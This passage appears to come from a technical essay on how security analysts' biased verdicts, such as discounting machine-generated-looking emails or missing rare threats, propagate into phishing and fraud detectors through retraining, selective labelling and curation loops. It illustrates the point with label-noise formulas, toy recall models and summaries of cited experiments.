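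A second expert would have helped in the Glassdoor study as well. In one review, a software developer praised the pay but said that no amount of money was enough. The expert scored it 0.12, a critical threat, while the models gave it 0.75 and 0.85. With only one expert, nobody can tell whether the expert noticed something the models missed or read the review in an unusual way.

Gelman and Hastings also had Sonnet write 385 synthetic reviews, 35 for each requested score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. No human scored them. The models' scores differed from the requested ones by about 0.09 on average, far less than the gap of about 0.25 between the models' and the expert's scores on real reviews. But the instructions to Sonnet specified positive or negative sentiment and didn't mention insider threats, so a review written to score 0.0 had to be bitter but didn't have to suggest any danger.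 The small gap shows that the models could recover the requested sentiment, but an experienced analyst might have put the same reviews in quite different risk levels, with or without a label identifying them as machine-generated.

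## How biased verdicts become a biased model

A detector trained on analysts' verdicts learns to predict what an analyst would decide about a text. If the analysts tend to err in one direction, the detector can predict their verdicts accurately and still be wrong about threats.

### From verdicts to scores

For example, a detector might receive 100 emails that all ask for payment to a new account and are too alike for it to tell apart. Sixty are attacks and 40 are genuine. The analysts miss 35% of the attacks and wrongly flag 12% of the genuine emails, so they label 39 attacks and about 5 genuine emails as threats. Retrained on these labels, the detector learns to give such emails a score of about 0.44, although 60% of them are attacks.

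To put this generally, let η (eta) be the true probability that a text is a threat, m the analysts' miss rate and f their false-alarm rate. A "threat" verdict can arise in two ways. Either the text is a threat and the analyst catches it, which has probability (1 − m)η, or the text is benign and the analyst wrongly flags it, which has probability f(1 − η). The probability of a "threat" verdict, written η̃, is the sum:

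η̃ = (1 − m)η + f(1 − η) = f + (1 − m − f)η

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which m and f can differ from text to text. The simple version assumes that, within each class, errors don't depend on the text, so analysts are as likely to miss a blatant threat as a subtle one. It also assumes that the detector has enough data to learn how often each kind of text gets a "threat" verdict.

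With m = 0.35 and f = 0.12, the learned score is 0.12 + 0.53η, which exceeds 0.5 only when η exceeds 0.38 / 0.53, or about 0.72. A 50% cut-off on the learned score therefore flags only texts whose true probability of being a threat is above about 72%.

With a detector trained on such verdicts, even a certain threat scores only 0.65. Dana's firm quarantines emails that score above 0.80, so it would quarantine nothing. Her email's score of 0.41 would correspond to a true probability of being a threat of about 55%.

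Errors that are equally common in both directions do less damage. If both error rates are 10%, the learned score passes 50% exactly when the true probability does. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if some texts are mislabelled more often than others, as long as the two error rates for each text are equal and below 50%. This protection applies only to a 50% cut-off. With an 80% cut-off and the same 10% error rates, the detector flags only texts whose true probability is above 87.5%.

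As long as m and f are the same for every text and add up to less than 1, the detector still ranks texts correctly. The firm could repair the first detector by lowering its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.385, the score it gives a text with a true probability of 50%. Calculating that cut-off requires m and f, which the firm could estimate from gold items.

Real errors are rarely so uniform. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025), whose applications include sorting warranty claims, assumes that people make more mistakes on items the model is unsure about. These errors don't necessarily spoil the ranking, because they depend on how doubtful the text is, but errors that depend on a text's style are harder to repair.

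### When style changes the miss rate

An analyst who dismisses generated texts as tests will miss more of the threats among them. In the table, the error rates depend on whether a text looks synthetic. The rates are invented, and the last row reverses the bias, because nobody has measured the direction of the bias in security analysts.

| Texts | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True probability needed to score above 0.5 | Score if the true probability is 65% |
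|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 20% | 12% | 56% | 0.56 |
| Synthetic-looking, discounted as a test | 35% | 12% | 72% | 0.46 |
| Synthetic-looking, discounted heavily | 50% | 12% | No probability is high enough | 0.37 |
| Synthetic-looking, treated with suspicion | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.63 |

If analysts discount synthetic-looking texts as in the second row, the detector learns two thresholds, 56% for ordinary-looking texts and 72% for synthetic-looking ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it stops an ordinary-looking email that has a 65% chance of being a threat but delivers a synthetic-looking one with the same chance. This difference arises without anyone programming it, because training adjusts the detector to match the verdicts. Since the verdicts vary with style, the detector matches them better by using style as a feature.

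Analysts may know that a text is machine-generated only from a folder name, but software can often detect this from the wording, as the classifier tested by Bethany and colleagues did. A detector retrained on the analysts' biased verdicts can therefore learn to give lower scores to text written in that style, including an attacker's generated email that arrives without a folder name.

The detector learns to treat styles differently only if the label is correlated with style. If a team labeled a random half of its texts "synthetic", whoever wrote them, analysts would miss 20% of threats in one half and 35% in the other, whatever the style. The detector would then learn a single threshold of about 63%.

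Lowering the cut-off can't fully repair a detector that has learned two thresholds, because the detector ranks some emails in the wrong order. An ordinary-looking email with a 55% chance of being a threat scores 0.49, while a synthetic-looking one with a 65% chance scores 0.46. An analyst working down the list would reach the less likely threat first. The firm would need a separate cut-off for each style, 0.46 for ordinary-looking texts and 0.385 for synthetic-looking ones, and would need to measure the analysts' errors on each style.

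Testing the detector against the analysts' own verdicts can hide the problem. In a study of bias against groups of people, *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) construct an example with two groups. All the labels are correct in the first group, and a quarter are wrong in the second. A classifier that finds half of the labelled positives in each group actually finds half of the real positives in the first group and two thirds in the second. A firm that adjusted its detector to catch equal shares of the threats its analysts identified in both styles could likewise catch unequal shares of the real ones.

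### Why rare threats raise the miss rate

Even without an origin label, analysts may miss many threats because of the *prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in visual search experiments has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40% or more. Miss rates rise mainly because people require more evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) changes little.

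The effect also occurs with email. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock briefly trained 30 undergraduates to recognize phishing, then gave them a stream of emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the stream, and the students weren't told the proportion. They detected attacks less accurately when the proportion was 1%. At that rate, each student saw only three attacks in 300 emails, too few to estimate an individual's miss rate. Still, the experiment suggests that better filters make people more likely to miss the few attacks that get through.

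Feedback can also make people more reluctant to report something rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report one if they were told after each answer whether it was right, though the effect was smaller in the professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no effect. People who are repeatedly told that they were right to answer "no" will conclude that blasts are rare.

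The bias can also outlast the feedback. Novices who had feedback in the first half of the experiment remained reluctant to report blasts in the second half, even though half the cells were then blasts. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar carry-over among many online volunteers who judged skin lesions.

People who get no feedback and don't know how rare the positives are may instead label more ambiguous cases positive as positives become rarer. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged the ethics of scientific proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants called more of the ambiguous ones unethical. In security, this would raise the false-alarm rate instead of the miss rate. Judging an email is also more like judging a proposal than like looking at a cell.

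Analysts rarely learn whether each verdict was right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, points out that a firm wouldn't need a human screener if it already knew the answer. But medical experts have shown the prevalence effect without feedback when they knew how rare the disease was, and analysts know that threats are rare. On balance, analysts seem more likely to miss more threats than to raise more false alarms, though the ethics experiment is a reason to doubt this.

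### More reviewers and a shared bias

The usual remedy for bad labels is a majority vote. If three reviewers make independent errors, each with miss rate m, the majority misses a threat when two or three of them do:

3m²(1 − m) + m³

Voting lowers a miss rate of 35% to 28%, but it raises a miss rate that is above 50%, as in the earlier example of the "synthetic" banner.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which students looked for blast cells, and found that combining judgements can increase misses when blasts are rare. The experimenters had told the students the share of blasts before each block and gave them no feedback. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. At that rate, a majority of three independent reviewers would miss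 about 51.6%, and a majority of seven about 52.4%. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' actual judgements in groups of one, three, five and seven, the miss rate rose with group size in the 10% condition but fell in the conditions where blasts were more common.

Voting may not help even when the miss rate is below 50%, because that rate may be an average of very different rates. Suppose half of the attacks are obvious and analysts miss 10% of them, while the other half are letters like Dana's and analysts miss 60% of them, for an average of 35%. A majority vote of nine analysts would miss almost none of the obvious attacks but 73% of the letters. That is 37% of all attacks, slightly worse than a single analyst. If analysts had the same 35% chance of missing every attack, the vote would miss only 17%.

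Voting can also strengthen the bias in the detector. For a bank-account letter that is certainly an attack, a detector would learn a score of 0.40 if trained on single verdicts but 0.27 if trained on majority verdicts.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by the difficulty of the item, by each reviewer's lasting habits, and by passing conditions such as distraction. Adding reviewers tends to average out errors from distraction, and errors from habits if those differ from person to person, but not an error that the item causes in nearly everyone. A "synthetic" banner that every analyst sees acts like a difficult item, so adding analysts tends not to average out the error it causes.

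Asking analysts to recheck their labels has the same weakness. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, propose using part of a labelling budget to recheck labels, and argue that asking the same expert again can work as well as asking several. Their calculation assumes that errors are rare and independent, although they acknowledge that real errors may be correlated. An analyst who passed the bank-account letter because she thought it was only a test will probably pass it again if it comes back in the same folder.

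A model that selects the most informative items for labelling normally learns faster than one given random items, but Forhad and Shi also found that it did worse when the labels were moderately noisy. If Ahadi and colleagues are right that people err most on the items a model classifies with the least confidence, a detector that sends analysts its least certain emails will get its worst labels on the emails that most affect its training.

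### A field experiment with blood cells

Epping and colleagues then tested several remedies and traced their effects on trained models. They recruited 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants looked for blasts among images of white blood cells. Two thirds of the images were presented to participants as unlabelled, and blasts always made up 20% of these. The other third were gold items, which gave participants feedback and determined their ranking in the contest.

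The researchers varied the share of blasts among the gold items and the form of the answer, which gave four conditions:

| Answer | 20% of gold items were blasts | 50% of gold items were blasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 75 people | 67 people |
| Probability from 0% to 100% | 75 people | 73 people |

With 20% blasts among the gold items, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. With balanced gold items, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. But the balanced gold items also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to about 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

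Epping and colleagues next combined nine randomly chosen answers per image. With 20% gold items, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. Combined probabilities missed clearly fewer, even though individuals had done about equally well with both kinds of answer. An answer of "40%" still adds some evidence for a blast, which is lost if the person can only say "no".

*Recalibration* adjusts these probabilities to agree better with the known answers on the gold items. The adjusted probability p′ comes from the stated probability p by

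ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where α stretches or compresses the answers and β shifts them up or down. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1, an answer of 35% becomes 59%, while 5% becomes only 13%. The first answer crosses the 50% line and the second stays well below it.

The researchers first fitted α and β separately for each person. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, this increased individuals' misses to about 60% of blasts, although their false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues say that individual recalibration can be unstable when each person sees few gold items and can overcorrect when positives are rare. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 trials saw about 67 gold items, about 13 of them blasts.

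But even a perfect adjustment would probably have raised the miss rate. Only one cell in five is a blast, so a moderately skilled person who gives honest probabilities will often rate a real blast below 50%. The original error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the earlier formula gives a best criterion of about 0.94. At that criterion, someone with that d′ would miss 58% of blasts and wrongly flag about 5% of the other cells. Both rates are close to those observed. Recalibration reduced the total number of errors, but more of the remaining errors were misses, which usually do more harm than false alarms.

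Averaging nine of these cautious answers didn't help much, and the miss rate stayed at around 55%. If the base rate is 20% and nine people with independent evidence each report 35%, each has found some sign of a blast. Their combined evidence would justify a probability above 99%, but their average is still 35%. Real reviewers share some of their evidence, so 99% is too high, but the average was clearly too low. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

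A second recalibration, fitted to the averages instead of the individuals, corrected this. The miss rate fell to about 9%, the lowest of any method with 20% gold items, and false alarms stayed at about 3%.

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images the networks hadn't seen. The networks' errors followed the same pattern as the labels' errors. Networks trained on the combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels. With 20% gold items, the networks trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts. In every case, the networks' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they had learned from.

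Epping and colleagues take the fall from 28% to 24% as a sign that networks may not inherit the whole bias. The result also shows that the simple formula describes these errors poorly. If people had missed every blast with the same 28% probability, a blast would have a learned score of about 0.72, and a network with enough data should have recognised nearly all of them, but the networks missed 24%. People probably missed some kinds of blast much more often than others, and the networks learned to miss those kinds too. Lack of data may also explain part of the misses, because the training set had only 150 blasts and 150 other cells, which the researchers rotated to make 600 images.

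### From cells to emails

The label-error formula and the arithmetic of voting apply to any yes-or-no verdict, including one about an email. The figures of 9%, 24% and 28% don't transfer, because they come from a visual task with one contest platform's users. Epping and colleagues warn that the bias may be stronger or weaker in fields such as security screening. All their images showed real cells, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of labeling an item "synthetic", and a remedy that worked against the prevalence effect might not work against a "synthetic" banner.

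Recalibrating scores with a single adjustment for the whole team keeps them in the same order when α is positive, so it can't correct a ranking that places a synthetic-looking email below a less dangerous ordinary one. A firm would have to fit α and β separately for each style, which requires enough gold threats in both.

Balanced gold items would also be harder to assemble for security text. If a firm combined generated attacks with harmless real mail, analysts could again infer every answer from the text's origin, and the feedback would train them to suspect machine style instead of discounting it. The next detector would then learn from their new verdicts.

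Even well-made gold items involve a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which depends on how rare threats are. In the cell experiment, one image in five was positive. If instead 1% of 10,000 emails are threats, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches one more attack, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 99 false alarms. Epping and colleagues suggest measuring errors with a second set of gold items in realistic proportions, separate from the balanced set used for feedback. A firm could then check whether its analysts now raise too many false alarms, although with only 1% threats, it would need thousands of items to estimate the miss rate well.

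## What happens when a detector is retrained on verdicts again and again

Retraining once on biased verdicts gives a firm a biased detector. If the firm then uses that detector to choose which emails its analysts review, the bias also affects which emails get a verdict, and a small error can become large over several rounds of retraining.

### How a detector selects its own training data

*Selective labelling* means labelling only the items that the current model flags for review. As an invented example, suppose a firm receives 100 fraudulent letters like Dana's in a month, and its analysts read only the emails the detector flags.

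1. The detector flags 80 of the letters and delivers the other 20.
2. The analysts recognise 56 of the 80 as threats and label 24 benign.
3. Nobody reviews the 20 delivered letters. The firm either records them as benign, because nobody objected, or leaves them out of the training data.
4. The firm trains the next detector. If it recorded the delivered letters as benign, 56% of the fraudulent letters in the data carry the label "threat". If it left them out, the share is 70%, but the data contain no example of whatever made those 20 hard to detect.
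5. The next detector flags fewer such letters, so the analysts see fewer of them the following month.

Better analysts could correct the 24 wrong verdicts, but they couldn't supply the missing ones. Doctors face a similar problem, called *verification bias*, when only the patients who looked ill enough get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on verification bias from 1983, and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising selective labels in machine learning.

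Card fraud detectors get their labels in much the same way as email detectors. In the system described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), an alert triggers both the investigation and the label. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that transactions without an alert stay unlabelled unless the customer complains, possibly days later. For email, Dana's report button serves the same purpose as the customer's complaint. It catches some of the threats that the detector missed, but mostly those that an employee finds odd. An email that fools both the detector and the employee gets no label.

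Blocking creates the reverse problem. If a bank refuses to open an account, it never learns whether the applicant was honest. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how later fraud models learn from such refusals as if each were a proven fraud. A firm that counts every quarantined email as a threat without opening it would likewise train its next detector to repeat the false alarms.

### A toy model of shrinking recall

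A simple equation shows how the missing labels add up. Let q(t) be the detector's recall in round t for one kind of threat, meaning the share of those threats that it flags, and let m be the analysts' miss rate. The analysts then confirm a share (1 − m)q(t) of all such threats. A detector usually recognises more than exact copies of its training examples, so let g be the gain from generalisation. With g = 1.2, the next detector catches 20% more of these threats than the analysts confirmed:

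q(t+1) = min(1, g(1 − m)q(t))

Recall grows if g(1 − m) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For g = 1.2, recall grows only if the miss rate m is below 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. The table starts from a recall of 0.80, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Analysts' miss rate | Multiplier per round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
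| 20% | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 35% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

In the earlier invented example, analysts missed 20% of threats in ordinary-looking texts and 35% in synthetic-looking ones that they discounted as tests. If the detector started out equally good at both, after five rounds its recall would be 0.65 for ordinary-looking threats and 0.23 for synthetic-looking ones. The 15-point difference in analysts' miss rates would have grown into a 42-point gap in the detector's recall. If analysts were instead suspicious of machine style and missed only 10%, recall for synthetic-looking threats would rise to 1. False alarms would probably rise too, but the equation doesn't track them.

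The result depends heavily on g, which nobody seems to have measured for an email detector. In Winokur and colleagues' test, members of the public missed 25.3% of phishing emails. If analysts missed the same share, g would have to be at least 1.34 to keep recall from falling.

The equation also assumes that m stays constant and that each detector learns only from the latest verdicts. A firm that keeps its old, correctly labelled threats in the training set should see a slower fall, at least while attackers still use similar texts. But the prevalence effect could speed up the fall, because threats may become rarer in the analysts' queue as the detector flags fewer of them.

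A detector that nobody retrains can get worse too, because attackers change their methods. If its recall fell by a tenth each round, it would drop from 0.80 to 0.47 in five rounds. A retrained detector would end above 0.47 with a miss rate of 20% and below it with a miss rate of 30%.

### Why the fall is hard to notice

If every confirmed threat comes from a flagged email, a firm that measured recall on its own labels would get 100% in every round, because it would count only threats the detector had caught, even while true recall fell from 80% to 33%. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes a milder version of this problem in hospitals. Testing a model only on patients with known results can overstate how well it works, particularly if it does best on the kinds of patients who usually get tested.

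What the firm would notice is that its analysts confirm fewer fraudulent letters, about 23 a month after five rounds instead of 56. That drop could have three causes:

- Ordinary label error, in which the analysts read the letters but call more of them benign. This can happen even if they review every email. Gold items would reveal it.
- Selective labelling, in which the letters still arrive but fewer reach an analyst. To check this, the firm can run the old and the new detector on the same stored letters and see whether the new one misses letters that the old one caught. It can also look for threats among the emails it delivered.
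- A real change in the threats, for example because the attackers have moved on to fake invoices. Both detectors would then still flag the stored letters, and a search of the delivered mail would find few new ones.

The causes can also occur together. If attackers have changed their wording, a detector that still recognises all the stored letters may miss the new ones, so the firm also needs to check delivered mail.

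Software that monitors data for changes can't replace these checks. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), monitoring without labels can detect only changes in the inputs. It could detect an increase in emails that mention new bank accounts, but it would miss a rise in the share of them that are fraudulent if the wording stayed the same. According to the same paper, fraud teams typically wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a decision was correct. If email fraud took as long to confirm, many labels would arrive after the attack had ended.

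### Labelling a random sample of delivered mail

A random audit breaks the loop by giving every delivered text a chance of being reviewed. If analysts label a random share r of the texts that the detector didn't flag, the equation becomes

q(t+1) = min(1, g(1 − m)[q(t) + r(1 − q(t))])

With g = 1.2, m = 0.30 and r = 10%, recall still drops from 0.80 to 0.46 in five rounds, but then levels off at about 0.34 instead of falling towards zero.

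The audit does much more if the firm weights its results. When analysts review one delivered text in ten, each audited text represents ten, so the firm should count it ten times in training. The weight cancels r, and the equation reduces to

q(t+1) = min(1, g(1 − m))

Recall is then 0.84 in every round, regardless of what the previous detector caught. It stays below 1 because the analysts miss 30% of the threats they read. An audit therefore corrects the bias in which texts are selected, but not the bias in the verdicts, including any label effect.

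Threats are so rare in delivered mail that a small audit is very noisy. If the 20 delivered letters were scattered among 100,000 emails each month, a monthly 1% sample would mean reading 1,000 emails and would contain one of the letters about once every five months. The firm would then count that letter a hundred times. Pooling several months would help, as would sampling more heavily from emails that mention payments and giving those emails smaller weights. The prevalence effect is also likely to raise the miss rate in such an audit, so the sample needs gold items mixed in.

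Some methods have reviewers spend part of their time on uncertain cases to learn from them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests one such family of methods, multi-armed bandits, and *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) also proposes collecting data through exploration.

Lenders often estimate the missing labels using "reject inference", described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, for instance by extrapolating from accepted ones. This takes no analyst time, but the estimates can be wrong exactly where the data are missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases people find very easy to dismiss may never appear in the labelled data.

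Another approach uses the experts' own decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-protection hotline where the outcome is known only for calls that someone chose to investigate. The missing outcomes made every method worse except the one trained only on human decisions, because those were all recorded. The paper's method for combining human decisions with observed outcomes did best except in its known failure mode. Relying on experts' consistency is risky for security teams because analysts who all saw the same "synthetic" banner may all make the same mistake.

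### What feedback gains

Security teams have good reasons to retrain on verdicts despite these risks. Analysts' feedback can reduce the false alarms that take up their time, and it can teach a detector about attacks that didn't exist when the firm first trained it. The paper on card fraud calls investigators' feedback very important for keeping up with change.

The survey of alert screening by Ndichu and colleagues reports that one system, which some of them helped build, cut false alarms by 53% on a company's logs. It also covers DeepCASE, which has analysts label groups of similar events instead of single events and reduced their workload by about 90%. Fewer false alarms should leave analysts more time for each remaining alert.

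These systems form a *closed loop* when analysts' verdicts automatically change what gets flagged later. For example, if analysts repeatedly mark an alert as a false alarm, the software might suppress similar alerts. The survey warns of "suppression drift" and of blind spots that attackers could control. According to the survey, nobody has yet built a formal, auditable way to feed verdicts back without these dangers. Attackers may also try to influence the verdicts. A similar problem can arise without retraining, because suppressions of false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules (*The Exclusion Ratchet*, 2026).

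Little evidence shows how often suppression drift happens. Of the survey's 87 core studies, only nine used real alert data or a working security centre, and the study that reported 53% fewer false alarms didn't follow its system over time. According to the survey, filters in production typically allow fewer than 2% of real attacks to be suppressed. A firm can't know whether it meets that limit unless someone checks the suppressed alerts.

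### Updating a detector with few labels

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested how much a few hundred labels can improve a detector that is already in use. They used two public datasets of security alerts and events, neither of which contains prose like Dana's email. AIT-ADS has about 588,000 records, 1% of them malicious, and BOTSv1 has about 5.1 million, 0.6% of them malicious.

They trained a detector on the early part of each dataset, then tested it on the rest in order. Whenever the detector's scores shifted noticeably, the PACT software chose recent alerts for labelling. Half had scores closest to the detector's cut-off, and the other half had the highest scores. The labels came from the datasets' answer keys, so the simulated analyst made no mistakes and was not affected by fatigue or bias.

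Compared with leaving the detector unchanged, PACT lowered false alarms by 43% on AIT-ADS, using 532 labels, and by 21% on BOTSv1, using 382. Over the whole AIT-ADS run, the detector missed 45 of about 5,700 attack alerts with PACT and 41 without it. The paper's average recall fell more sharply, from 82% to 72%, because it gives a stretch of the data with one attack alert as much weight as a stretch with hundreds. On BOTSv1, the detector missed 3,280 attack alerts with or without PACT, because most of the updates fell outside the 47 minutes in which the attack took place.

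The researchers also fixed the times of the updates and varied only how the software chose the alerts. On AIT-ADS this gave:

| Alerts sent for labelling | False alarms per million benign alerts | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (no updates) | 9,532 | 41 |
| Random | 22,013 | 34 |
| Closest to the cut-off | 9,532 | 41 |
| Highest scores | 8,701 | 152 |
| Half closest to the cut-off, half highest scores | 6,148 | 101 |

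Labelling only the highest-scoring alerts, which is close to selective labelling, led to nearly four times as many missed attacks as not updating the detector, even though every label was correct. In the toy model, recall can only rise when analysts are perfect and g is above 1, so this result means g must sometimes be below 1. But it comes from one test on one dataset, and on BOTSv1 the same choice of alerts did not change the number of missed attacks.

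Retraining a detector on a random audit sample can greatly increase false alarms. On BOTSv1, updating at regular intervals with random samples raised false alarms from about 3% of benign events to 32%. When the random samples were taken as the scores shifted, the detector flagged almost every benign event. Ndichu and colleagues suggest that random labels can be a poor match for the detector's cut-off. The cut-off on BOTSv1 was only 0.000006, and nobody reset it after the updates, so even a slight rise in all the scores could have pushed benign events over it.

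The random samples in this experiment also came from all recent events, and the software didn't weight them to reflect how common attacks were. With triggered sampling, 45% of the labels were attacks, compared with about 1% of the stream. A firm can avoid part of this problem by weighting its audit and choosing a new cut-off after each update. It can also use the audit only to measure recall, not for training.

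### Learning when to ask an analyst

A firm can change when the detector hands a case to a person instead of changing the detector itself. In *learning to defer*, a second model decides whether to accept the detector's answer or pass the case on. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that keeps learning from the analyst's replies.

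Their system first gives each alert a priority from "critical" down to "normal". If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that verdict. Otherwise the second model, called the agent, accepts the priority or defers to the analyst. The agent earns 1 to 9 points for deferring an alert whose priority was wrong, with the most points for critical alerts, and loses 5 for deferring one whose priority was right.

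The researchers simulated 12 weeks of round-the-clock work on two public network datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, with about 400 alerts an hour. The simulated analyst again always gave the dataset's correct label, and had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy for critical alerts rose from 84% with the detector alone to 98%, and the system deferred 37% fewer alerts than the baseline.

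On CICIDS2017, accuracy for critical alerts rose from 62% to 100%, but only for the 63% of critical alerts that the system had time to process. Accuracy across all critical alerts is about 86% if the unprocessed ones are counted at the detector's own accuracy. According to the survey, the accuracy measure is also nonstandard, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

Jalalvand and colleagues deliberately didn't retrain the detector during the 12 weeks, so their experiment can't show what repeated retraining does to it. But the agent has its own selective-labelling problem. It earns zero points for accepting a priority, whether right or wrong, because nobody checks. It can learn from a mistake only if it defers that alert.

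Random choices protect the agent. They make up about 75% of its choices at the start and, by the published formula, about 7% after 12 weeks. Some of them send the analyst an alert that the agent would otherwise have accepted, which works like a small random audit. A team that turned off the random choices to save analysts' time would lose this protection.

If a real analyst wrongly called an alert normal, the system would reuse that verdict for every identical alert and stop sending them for review. The mistake would persist even without retraining. This risk wouldn't appear in a simulation where the analyst is always right.

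### When people adapt to the detector

None of these experiments includes attackers who adapt to the detector. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies people who do adapt, though its examples are college applicants and borrowers. In each round, people change their applications to satisfy the previous model. The institution then retrains on all its old data, plus many new cases labelled by the model and a few labelled by people.

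They prove that, under their assumptions, the model accepts a larger share of applicants in every round. One of their examples shows why. A training set contains two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants have prepared for the old model, which accepts them all and labels them qualified, although one isn't. People label two more applicants, one as qualified and one as not. The share labelled "qualified" has now risen from 50% to 70%, so the next model accepts a larger share of applicants. If there are too few human labels compared with the model's own, the model eventually accepts everybody.

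Under some further conditions, the gap between the share accepted and the share truly qualified grows if the human labellers are unbiased or too generous, and shrinks, at least at first, if they are too strict. By analogy, analysts who dismiss generated emails as tests might speed up a detector's drift towards letting everything through, and overly suspicious analysts might slow it down.

Xie and Zhang checked their results on two synthetic datasets and two credit datasets, one partly synthetic and one real. With 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model, the acceptance rate tended towards 100%. They also simulated the human labels, and created bias by raising or lowering the probability of a "qualified" label, by 10 percentage points in one experiment.

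The theory assumes that people's changes are genuine, as when an applicant who studies for a test becomes better qualified. The proofs therefore don't cover phishing, because an attacker who rewrites a letter to get past a filter is still an attacker. The same mechanism could do more harm there, since each rewritten letter that gets through and goes into the training data as "benign" would make the next one easier to deliver.

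The proposed remedy is to draw each label at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. If a detector rates each of 100 delivered emails as 90% likely to be benign, ordinary self-labelling records all 100 as benign, while this method records about 90 as benign and 10 as threats. In the theory, this stabilises the share of people accepted, but it doesn't remove the human labellers' bias. It would also do little against an attacker who knows how to write for the filter, because a fraudulent letter rated 99% likely to be benign would still be labelled benign 99 times out of 100.

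## What happens when verdicts decide which synthetic texts are kept

A firm with few real examples of bank-account fraud might have a language model write a thousand letters like the one Dana received. Some will be poor, so analysts read them and keep the convincing ones. If the firm then trains the generator on the accepted letters, or rewrites its prompt to get more like them, the next thousand will be closer to what the analysts liked. In this process, called *curation*, a biased verdict affects which texts the generator writes next, whereas in a detector's retraining loop it mislabels a text.

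Nobody seems to have run such a loop with security analysts and security texts. The evidence consists of theorems about idealised generators, simulations with images and simple text, and one documented case with course reviews.

### How a preference compounds

Suppose half of the generated letters are polished and half are plain. The analysts associate polish with machines, so they accept 66% of the plain letters and only 40% of the polished ones. The accepted letters contain 1.65 plain ones for every polished one. If the retrained generator reproduces that mix, this ratio grows by a factor of 1.65 again in the next round. After five rounds it is about 12 to 1, and 92% of the letters are plain.

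Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a similar loop in which a person picks one favourite from K samples, as users of image generators often do. Each sample x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the person likes it. The chance of picking sample k is

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

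The next generator learns from the picked samples. As K grows, its probability of producing x approaches

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p(t))

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one kind of text over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, as in the example with the letters.

The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With few samples the shift is slower, because sometimes none of them, or all of them, are of the favoured kind. The table gives the favoured kind's share under the exact rule, for two equally common kinds of text whose rewards differ by 0.5.

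| Samples per choice | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 68% | 78% | 93% |
| 4 | 59% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Very many | 62% | 82% | 92% | 99% |

### What the theorems assume

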